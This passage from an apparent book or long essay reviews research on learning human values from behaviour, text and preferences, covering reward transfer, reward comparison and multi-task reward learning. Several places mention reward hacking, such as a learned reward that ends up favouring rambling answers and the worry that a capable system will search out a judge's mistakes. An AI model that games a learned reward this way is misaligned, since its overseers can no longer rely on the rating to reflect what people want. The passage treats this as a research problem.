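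Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Each user had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people's prejudices disappear when they stop to think.

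Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of people's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values that a language model found in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those of the accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but slightly negatively with those of the posts that the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

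People's likes and reposts also correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41). Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The evidence on replies is limited, because they made up only 6.8% of the actions Epstein and colleagues recorded.

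A program could therefore learn more from a log by giving more weight to reposts than to replies. But the researchers found this difference by asking people about their values, and could not have found it from the log alone. Others have built feeds directly from what people say. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them, 29% preferred the baseline feed, and the rest had no preference. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studied young American adults and recommends ranking by stated preferences to complement engagement, not replace it.

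### What people write about conduct

In most text, the writer is reporting, judging or excusing what people did, not recording their choices. Text is worse than a demonstration in one respect, because how often an action appears in it does not match how often people do it.

Suppose 10,000 cashiers handle money one day and ten steal some. The local newspaper reports five of the thefts and leaves out the 9,990 honest cashiers. If an IRL program treated the newspaper as a set of demonstrations, it would infer that cashiers strongly prefer stealing. Novels similarly overrepresent murder and adultery, and memoirs overrepresent behaviour that makes the author look good.

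But the newspaper also calls these acts thefts, and it may mention that the employer was furious and that a judge sent one of the cashiers to prison. Someone who had never met a cashier could learn from five such reports that people think stealing is wrong, even though the newspaper left out the honest cashiers.

Text can also supply the alternatives and reasons that other records lack. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet refuses to marry Mr Collins, although he will inherit her family's house. Her friend Charlotte Lucas soon accepts him, and explains that she isn't romantic and wants only a comfortable home. A parish register would record only Charlotte's marriage, while the novel also describes Elizabeth's refusal, what each woman stood to lose by refusing, and why they chose differently. Jane Austen invented these events, but readers would not have found them convincing if she had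 been wildly wrong about what people care about.

Text is particularly useful for exceptions, such as the surgeon's need for consent, and for situations no one has faced. For example, people have written at length about whether they would want to live for a thousand years.

To use any of this as evidence, a program needs a model of why people write what they do. The usual demonstrator models cover how a reward function leads to actions, but not how it leads to a memoir or a newspaper column.

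### Programs that predict judgements and choices

Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by training language models to predict what people will say or do, without inferring a reward function. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021) presented an early example, Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million judgements that people had made about everyday situations. People who checked its answers to new questions accepted about 92% of them.

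Members of the public soon got worse answers from Delphi, including one that approved of genocide if it made everybody happy. Critics also objected that Delphi presented its annotators' average opinion as the truth about what is right. The odd answers are partly due to Delphi's age, and current models would rarely give them. The objection about averages applies to any model that learns morality from people's judgements.

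In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices, using more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur gave the choices they made a probability of about 0.64 (geometric mean), compared with 0.57 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. It also predicted choices well in some experiments that were left out of training.

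Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur predicts people's choices by understanding the tasks. They removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with a command to always answer J. A model that followed this command would have predicted people's choices very badly, but Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies partly on statistical patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last answer. Centaur did better with the proper instructions, so they had some effect on its predictions.

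Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain how a model can predict well for the wrong reason. In one task, a person chooses repeatedly between two options. The first pays off 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns. But if it plays the game itself, it never switches. When Centaur played, its choices changed only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never adapted at all.

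The two groups disagree about another task, which measures how much people explore when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored about as much as people did when it played by itself, but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more turns. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports other critics' complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits and react faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition.

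Many of these experiments told people what to aim for, such as earning points. A model could predict every choice in them and learn only that people try to earn points when asked to. For learning values, this problem matters much more than whether Centaur thinks as people do.

Simulations of particular people are closer to what Russell had in mind, because they combine a language model's general knowledge with information about one person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also surveyed them. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict each person's answers to other questions about subjects such as politics, religion and family.

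| Method | Correct answers to survey questions |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from a fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| Simulation from the whole interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as they matched their own. This is good evidence that a general model can learn a lot about someone's attitudes from a conversation.

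It was much worse at predicting choices that involved real money. In five games about sharing and trust, the average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice every time. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without revealing how those values affect what they do. It is unclear whether this makes the interviews worse evidence about values. Someone who praises generosity and then keeps the money may not value generosity much, or may have fallen short of something she does value.

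Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got more discouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave language models each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the models with the same people in 19 new studies. For a typical question, the correlation between the models' answers and the people's was only 0.20. The models' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts and 0.734 for models given no information about the person.

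The two studies are not directly comparable. Peng and colleagues asked new questions on subjects as varied as luxury goods and hiring algorithms, whereas Park and colleagues' survey questions were mostly on subjects covered in the interviews or close to them. Knowing someone's views on religion and family may be of little help in predicting which handbag she would buy. Park and colleagues found that their simulations from demographic facts resembled a generic person more than the real one, but that adding interviews and surveys reversed this.

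### Whether learning values turned out to be easier than people feared

In 2007, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes. A man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her out. Any current chat model can explain why he wouldn't want that. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this ability should change people's minds about how hard it is to align AI with human values. His argument went roughly as follows:

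1. Yudkowsky and others treated it as a major difficulty to produce a function that people could use to tell how good an outcome is by human standards.
2. GPT-4 can judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people can.
3. Developers can consult its judgements and use them to train other systems.
4. So this part of the problem was easier than those writers expected.

Barnett did not claim that this solves alignment, or that GPT-4 cares about what it judges to be good.

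Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable machine to understand human values, just as it would understand chemistry, and that the hard part was making it act on them. Bensinger had already made this point in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Yudkowsky has also said that the story of the burning building was about how hard it is to put human values into the device, not about whether the device could understand them.

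Barnett had anticipated this reply. He agreed that they expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but this knowledge would be of little use to people if it existed only inside a machine already too dangerous to consult. With GPT-4, people have the knowledge before such a machine exists, in a form they can inspect and test.

That seems to me an important difference, and premise 2 has only become stronger since 2023.

 

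Premise 3 is more doubtful. A judge that is right about ordinary outcomes may be wrong about the strange ones a system finds when it searches for the highest rating. Wiliński and colleagues' frozen reward failed this way when it ended up rewarding rambling answers. A large model would be harder to fool than a reward with eight features, but a more capable system would also search harder for the judge's mistakes.

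Barnett's argument also concerns outcomes that most people would judge the same way. Nearly everyone agrees about the mother in the burning building, so a model can learn the answer from text without knowing anything about the man who made the wish. Whether he would want her to move in with him afterwards depends on the two of them, so the most common answer could easily be wrong for him.

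## Whether a reward learned in one task holds in another

Whatever method a machine uses to learn what someone wants, it will have to act in situations that its data didn't cover. Transfer means using a reward function learned in one task or environment in a different one. It is the main advantage that IRL is supposed to have over copying people's actions. Success on a narrow task would be poor evidence about learning broad values if the learned reward function didn't transfer at all.

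### Freezing a reward and starting again

To test transfer, researchers learn a reward from demonstrations in one setting and freeze it, so that new data can't correct it. They then train a new agent on the frozen reward, usually in a changed setting, and score that agent by the true reward, which they know because they chose it. They compare its score with that of an agent trained on the true reward, to see how high the score could have been, and with that of an agent that copies the demonstrator's actions, to see whether inferring the reward helped.

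McKinney and colleagues found that rewards learned from preferences can fail even in the easiest version of the test, where only the agent is new. In a simulated running task, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of feedback made it run better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward did worse. The researchers suspect that the practised agent produced too few examples of bad running for the reward model to learn from. In a smaller, two-room world, the reward model gave high values to places the original agent rarely visited, which could draw a new agent there. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, but the researchers don't know whether it would help in larger tasks.

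Robot reward models that learn mostly from successes have a similar problem. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models score failed attempts unreliably, yet a beginner robot has to learn from those attempts.

Long training can also expose faults in a reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new agents trained with repaired rewards did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repairs.

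### Rewards that depend only on states

Reward D, which gives a bonus for turning left, stopped working for the commuter's neighbour when the council rebuilt the junction. One remedy is to allow only rewards that depend solely on the state.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives conditions for a learned reward to hold under any dynamics. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and all the states are linked in the same sense as in Cao and colleagues' result. Then a learned state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour equals the true one up to an added constant.

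The proof is easiest to follow when each action has one certain result. Any other reward that fits must differ from the true one by potential shaping, so the difference in state s is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A state-only reward can't vary with the action, so Φ must be the same at every state reachable from s in one step. The links between states extend this to all states, so Φ is constant.

Fu and colleagues also argue that a reward must depend only on the state to hold under every change of dynamics. That seems too strong, because Ng and colleagues proved that shaping based on where a move actually leads is safe in every environment.

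Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two programs against each other. A learner chooses actions, and a discriminator estimates the probability that each move came from the expert:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

The learner gets more reward for moves that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. After training, the researchers keep g as the reward and discard h, which is included to absorb the shaping. If f could be any function of states and actions, it would measure how much better each action is than the usual choice in that state. An agent trained on that would mostly repeat what the expert did in the old environment.

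In one test, the demonstrator reached a goal by going around the left side of a wall, and the researchers then moved the wall so the only route was around the right. Of the methods they compared, only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. In another test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. An agent trained on the learned reward found a new way to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −59 and didn't move forward.

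The restriction hurts performance when the true reward depends on actions, as some human values do. In a running task without transfer, it cut the score from 1,840 to 892.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) later tried adversarial IRL in the same kind of maze and got much worse results. The table shows average scores, where closer to zero is better.

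| Reward | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The agents that trained alongside the adversarial rewards did well, but new agents failed even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest the rewards were reasonable only for the moves the original agents made. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the learned reward explains optimal behaviour in every state, including those the demonstrator never visited.

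### Comparing rewards without training an agent

Training an agent also can't reveal mistakes that don't affect what it does in the test, as with the commuter's bypass. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who likes place A best, then B, then C, while the program wrongly ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, so nobody notices the mistake unless A closes.

They therefore proposed a way to compare two rewards directly, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes any potential shaping from each reward:

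C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, so the change cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over some chosen mix of moves:

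distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in shaping and units, and 1 if they are opposites. Suppose arriving at A, B and C is worth 2, 1 and 0 to the user, and the program learns 2, 0 and 1. If the mix includes each place equally often, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. The distance therefore shows the mistake even while A is open, when the program would still choose the place the user values most.

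Gleave and colleagues also prove that the distance limits how much an agent can lose by planning with the wrong reward, even under new dynamics:

loss ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K depends on how well the mix covers the moves the agents will make. With a uniform mix, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a maze with 49 squares and 5 actions, and γ = 0.99, the limit can be about 19 million times ‖R‖ times the distance, so it guarantees very little unless the distance is tiny. The distance was more useful in the experiments, where learned rewards further from the true one trained worse agents, including after the wall moved.

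The result depends on the choice of mix, though. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that was correct everywhere except at one spot behind the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's moves, 0.017 on random moves and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the adversarial rewards. An evaluator can catch such a fault only by including the right situations before knowing which ones will matter.

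*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC, a method for comparing reward functions, evaluates learned rewards on inputs outside their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) argues that people need to know how much reward they might lose, relative to the total available, and proves that EPIC puts no limit on this loss.

A bigger obstacle for human values is that EPIC needs the true reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest looking for clusters of learned rewards that agree with each other. Agreement is some evidence, but programs that miss the same factor will also agree. For example, programs that couldn't count lorries might all wrongly infer that the commuter disliked motorways.

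### Demonstrations from several environments

A program can identify a person's reward if it has her exact policy in each of two suitably different environments. With people, however, a program only ever has demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two such environments don't guarantee that a reward learned from demonstrations will transfer.

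*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-part limit on the loss in a new environment. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but didn't affect behaviour in any of the old ones, so more demonstrations there can't reduce it.

The experiments in that paper used small artificial worlds, simulated experts and known features. After 100 demonstrations in one environment, IRL lost 0.18 in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. Behaviour cloning, which infers no reward, lost 0.15. When the program spread its 100 demonstrations over ten very different environments, the loss fell to 0.03.

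In mazes, the program could choose the layouts in which it watched the expert, and it often chose ones where walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered evenly among the remaining squares, which showed that it had no preference among them. This experiment is efficient, but nobody could run it on a person, because that would mean cutting her off from everything she wants.

More often, demonstrations come from one controlled setting, such as a closed test track, and the machine has to work in another, such as city streets. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the program must first select one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations, for example by fixing the average reward in each state. Their guarantees apply to the selected reward. Errors in that reward carry over into planning for the new setting. Learning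 the reward and planning together makes the plan less sensitive to those errors than doing one after the other, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported this.

### New objects and new scenes

Robots more often face a cup in a new place, or a different cup, than a change in physics. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) learned rewards for inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a bulb from as few as five demonstrations. The system tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects and records their relative positions. A language model writes a formula that measures progress from these positions. The rewards carried over to new positions, camera angles and objects without retraining.

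This is a good result for robotics, but the learned formula is used only for a form of potential shaping, added to a signal for success or failure. By design, it can speed up learning but can't change which behaviour is best. The robot transferred a way of recognising progress, but its goal still came from the success signal.

In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a reward model gave meaningless rewards in a new scene it hadn't been trained on. A world model, a network trained on large amounts of data to predict what happens next, gave useful rewards there. In the paper's examples, only the policy trained with the world model succeeded. Researchers also test general-purpose reward models on unseen tasks and robot bodies, as in *Robometer* (2026).

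### From onions to money

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim of transfer. It examines whether a machine can learn a group's altruism from a video game and apply it to a new kind of decision.

The study recruited 300 US adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Two chefs in separate kitchens make onion soup for 60 seconds, and each has their own score. The left chef is close to the onions, while the right chef has to walk much further. The left chef can help by putting onions on a bridge between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup.

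Participants played the first and third rounds on the left. The other chef was a bot that asked for help, although participants didn't know it was a bot. In the second round they swapped sides, and half of them got a bot that helped them.

In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant only in that round, and it was smaller than the variation within each group. The groups also differed in other ways, such as gender, which Oliveira and colleagues mention as another influence on how people played. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants.

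People who received help in the second round gave away about twice as many onions in the third as they had in the first. One minute of receiving help therefore changed their behaviour by about as much as the difference between the groups. A program that had learned a fixed level of altruism from the first round would have underestimated how much these people gave in the third.

The researchers trained their IRL programs on 2,958 short records from the first round, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, the player gave the onion away. The researchers chose 18 numbers to describe each moment of the game, such as the chef's position relative to the stove and whether there was an onion on the bridge. They trained one reward on each group, plus one on only the altruistic records and one on only the selfish records.

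They then applied the rewards to six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took less walking than cooking in three of these, more in two, and about the same in one. In every layout, the reward learned from Latino participants still assigned sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the reward learned from White participants did. The participants had played only in the original kitchen, so it is unknown whether the rewards matched what people would do in the new ones.

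The last test replaced the kitchen with a donation task. At each of 100 steps, an AI agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had expenses of one or two units per step and occasionally received income, but the AI agent's income was much larger. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often than the one trained on White participants.

### What carried the altruism across

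The researchers carried over only two of the game's 18 numbers to the donation task. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They chose these matches by hand, and others were possible. For example, the game also recorded whether the player was holding an onion, which seems closer to having a resource than onions in a pot do.

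| Trained on | Value of the other agent having money | Value of having money |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish records | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Altruistic records | 1 | 1 |

Given these values, it would have been surprising if the agent with 0.27 had donated less than the agent with 0.08. The order stayed the same when the researchers changed the expenses and the number of steps, but those changes didn't test the link between onions and money.

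They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. Suppose one donated unit would keep the poorer agent from being broke for one step. Donating it gains 0.27 points for the AI agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the other. If the gift leaves the AI agent broke for a step when it would otherwise have had money, it loses 2 points, 1 that it would have received for having money and 1 from the penalty. Donating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of this is below 13.5% for the first agent or 4% for the second. Without the penalty, the limits would be 27% and 8%, so the penalty, which didn't come from anyone's behaviour, halves the risk that each agent will take to help.

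The most important gap is that no people did the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and say that if the two groups did not differ as the agents did, the AI would be culturally misaligned. One reason the groups might not differ that way is that participants received the same payment however many soups they delivered, so giving away an onion lost them only points. The researchers note that the difference between the groups might change if helping cost real money, which is what the donation task is about.

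In research by the anthropologist Lee Cronk, Maasai men in East Africa played a standard game about trusting another player with money. They behaved differently when the game was framed in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A program that recorded only the amounts of money would have had to learn two different rewards from the same men.

Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, predicted in a University of Washington statement that the approach would scale with more data, and more varied data, from each culture. Variety seems much more important than quantity. Another million rounds in the same kitchen would give a more precise estimate than 0.27, but wouldn't show whether the estimate applies to money. Records of the same people sharing food, time and money might show that, if a program could learn what these kinds of sharing have in common.

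### Letting a language model make the link

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) automated the step that Oliveira and colleagues did by hand. In its example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot must later choose among new objects. A program that compares pictures picks a dish scrubber, and one that compares words picks a toothbrush. GIFT has a language model infer the purpose of the demonstrations, such as packing art supplies. It then treats modelling clay as if it were the paintbrush, so the robot can use the old reward unchanged.

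They tested this in four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. The method was better than the alternatives at predicting which of two robot movements a simulated user would prefer, by about 20% in the two harder tasks and 7% in the other two. One of the alternatives used the same language model without first inferring a purpose, so the demonstrations contributed something.

Amin and colleagues warn that the model may infer a purpose that is too broad or too narrow. Someone who packs a paintbrush might want art supplies in general, including clay, or only painting supplies. Similarly, giving away an onion could express generosity in general, generosity with food, or generosity with points that aren't worth anything.

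The evidence for transfer is strongest when only the layout or the objects change. A reward can also transfer to new dynamics if it depends only on states or if the demonstrations come from varied environments, although adversarial IRL has also failed in its original maze. In the two studies that went furthest beyond the original situation, a person or a language model had to match parts of the new situation to parts of the old one.

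None of these experiments shows that a human value transferred, because that would require evidence of what the same people want in the new situation. Oliveira and colleagues could collect such evidence by inviting their 300 participants back to play the donation game with real money. If the number of onions each person gave away helped predict their donations, even when the game was framed differently, that would be good evidence that the program had learned something about generosity beyond how people share onions.

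## Whether values can be assembled from task-level rewards

Even if a reward rarely holds far from the task where a machine learned it, the machine might still learn a person's broad values by combining rewards from many tasks. It could learn one reward from how a woman drives, another from how she cooks and another from how she treats her colleagues. In a new situation, it would work out which of these rewards applied and add them up. With enough tasks, the collection might cover most of her life.

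Assembling values from task-level rewards has the advantage that each reward would be small enough to test. Nobody has tried this for all the tasks in a person's life, but researchers have combined rewards from a handful of tasks in several ways.

### Tasks with similar rewards

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks whose rewards are similar but not identical. They used a nine-by-nine grid with squares of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Three simulated experts agreed about dirt, grass and lava, but one liked only silver, one liked only gold and one liked both. The program received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two experts and at most 100 from the remaining one. It learned all three rewards together, with a penalty for straying from their average:

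penalty = (λ / 2) · ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

θᵢ contains the reward weights for expert i, θ̄ is the average of all the experts' weights, and λ sets how strongly the program pulls them together.

With two demonstrations from the remaining expert, the program learned a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour in all five runs. Ordinary IRL, which used only that expert's demonstrations, needed at least 50 even in its best run. But with no demonstrations from that expert, the program failed if the expert liked only one metal. Learning from related tasks therefore greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task, but didn't always eliminate the need for them.

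A version with neural networks did much worse. A car had to reach a flag on one of two hills and avoid a decoy on the other. When the goal could be on either side, adversarial IRL couldn't reliably learn even a single task from 100 demonstrations, so the multi-task version had nothing useful to share between tasks. New agents trained on the learned rewards also mostly failed. Yoo and Seo (2022), in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had more success by splitting demonstrations into sub-tasks automatically and giving the reward network the robot's current sub-task as an input.

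### One reward for each room

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked designers to write a separate reward for each room a household robot works in. The robot has to keep its distance from people, especially their heads, and from fragile objects. An engineer who tunes a single reward for all the rooms often fixes the robot's behaviour in one room and breaks it in another.

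Their program treats each of these rewards as evidence about a single true reward. It assumes that the path a designer's reward produces in its own room probably scores well under the true reward:

P(θ̃ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ; θ))

Here θ̃ is the reward the designer wrote for room M, θ is a candidate for the true reward, and ξ is the best path in that room under θ̃. The program multiplies these probabilities across rooms to find which candidates fit best.

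Thirty people wrote a separate reward for each environment in a grid world, and sixty did the same for a simulated robot arm. This took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments at once, and it led to 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible behavior) in environments they hadn't seen. But the experimenters showed them the path to aim for, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted.

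The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. Ratner and colleagues found that people finished faster in environments where many rewards produced the right path, but the resulting combined reward did worse in new environments. If almost any reward works in an environment, finding one that works there reveals little about the true reward. This is a problem for anyone who wants to divide life into tasks that are easy to learn, because the easiest tasks may be the least informative.

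### Common sense across tasks

A household robot has different goals when it mops the floor and when it takes out the rubbish, but in both tasks it should handle delicate objects carefully and avoid wasting electricity. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward into a part specific to each task, which engineers supply, and a "common-sense" part shared by all the tasks, which the program learns.

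The demonstrations came from simulated robot arms trained on both parts of the reward. In one set of experiments, common sense meant moving part of the arm at a target speed. In another, it meant keeping the total size of the arm's commands near a target. Glazer and colleagues chose these simple rules, which don't depend on the task, to test whether IRL could learn even those.

When the program learned from 60,000 demonstrations of one task, the arm that trained alongside the reward learned to move at the right speed. A new arm trained on the finished reward did not, even with the same task and target position. The learned reward's correlation with the true one was only 0.18. The table shows the results with more varied demonstrations.

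| Source of the common-sense reward | Where a new arm used it | Speed as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Five target positions in one task | New positions, same task | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| Five target positions in one task | A different task | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Five target positions in each of six tasks | An unseen task | 0.86 |
| None, task reward only | The same unseen task | 0.40 |

With six tasks, the correlation on the unseen task rose to 0.88, and the arm still completed the task 98.9% of the time. This is good evidence that variety helps a program find what tasks have in common. It also counts against learning a reward for each task separately and then combining them, because the separate rewards may not even work in their own tasks.

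The engineers' task rewards mattered too. When Glazer and colleagues had a program learn the whole reward for each task, including the goal, its success rate on the test task was only 67.5%, even though it had demonstrations of that task. A target speed is also a very modest piece of common sense. Handling objects with care is more complicated, because it means something different for an egg than for a hammer.

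### One reward for each value

Another option is to divide the reward by value instead of by task. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of named values, such as comfort and sustainability. For each value, the program learns a reward from pairs of behaviours, where each pair comes with a number for how much better one behaviour serves that value than the other. It then uses IRL to infer from a person's actions how much weight they give each value.

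In a simulated fire, the two values were professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible, whatever the consequences). The program learned a reward for each value from 10,000 graded comparisons, and recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave the two values to within about 0.002.

The program learned the weights less accurately on a map of Shanghai's roads, where the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One simulated driver gave them weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the program learned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Its routes still matched the driver's perfectly, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. It therefore gave sustainability some weight when the driver gave it none. This error would matter if the driver later had to choose between a fast car and a clean one.

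*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. People compare behaviours on each value and overall. The program learns one shared meaning for each value and a few sets of weights for the values, and assigns each person to the set that fits best. An earlier version, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), dealt with one-off choices rather than sequences of actions.

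Both 2026 studies used simulated people and assumed that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. That assumption is plausible for travel time but less so for fairness, which, as the researchers note, can mean balanced give and take or an equal share of the work. The list of values also has to come from another source. Still, weights over named values are easy to inspect, so a person could check her own and object to them.

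### The exchange-rate problem

The relative weights of two values can't be interpreted until the units of their scores are fixed. In an example from the study of individual agents, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city centre totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway. Measuring time in units half as long doubles the efficiency scores to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the totals are then −9.2 and −9.6, so she goes through the city centre.

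Rewards from separate tasks have no common unit. Suppose an assistant has learned one reward from records of how a woman drives and another from records of how she works. Leaving the office an hour early scores +2 on the driving reward because she avoids the worst traffic, but −1 on the work reward because she leaves a report unfinished. Whether she should go depends on how much a point of one reward is worth in points of the other, and neither set of records shows that.

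The cause is the sensitivity β, since we can infer only the product of β and the reward from a person's choices. If a program assumes β is 1 in both tasks, it will get the size of the rewards wrong whenever the person's true β is different. The table converts +2 and −1 into her units under three possibilities for β.

| Her β when driving | Her β at work | Value of avoiding traffic | Value of leaving the report | Total |
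|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | +2 | −0.25 | +1.75 |

All three possibilities fit her records equally well, and more records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Leaving early is a mistake if her β for driving is more than twice her β for work. If she never makes mistakes, her behaviour gives no information about the scale of either reward.

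People are more consistent at things they have practised. A program that assumed she has the same β in every task would therefore infer that she cares most about whatever she does most reliably, even when that reliability comes from skill.

The economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem supports adding the rewards up, but it doesn't supply the weights. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) cites the theorem as suggesting that maximising a fixed weighted sum of correct utility functions leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning that no alternative would do better by one function without doing worse by another. Leaving early and staying late are both Pareto-optimal here, so the theorem doesn't determine which to choose.

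The experiments above avoided this problem because the researchers had already put everything on one scale. Gleave and Habryka generated all their demonstrations with the same amount of random error. Ratner and colleagues assumed a single true reward, with features that recurred across environments. Glazer and colleagues supplied the task rewards as numbers, so the program could measure common sense against them. In the firefighter study, each simulated person's choices involved both values at once.

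### Choices that connect two tasks

As that last design shows, the assistant needs to see the woman choose when both traffic and work are at stake in order to learn the exchange rate. If it watches her on days with different amounts of traffic, it can look for the traffic level at which she leaves early half the time. The two considerations balance at that level, whatever her β is.

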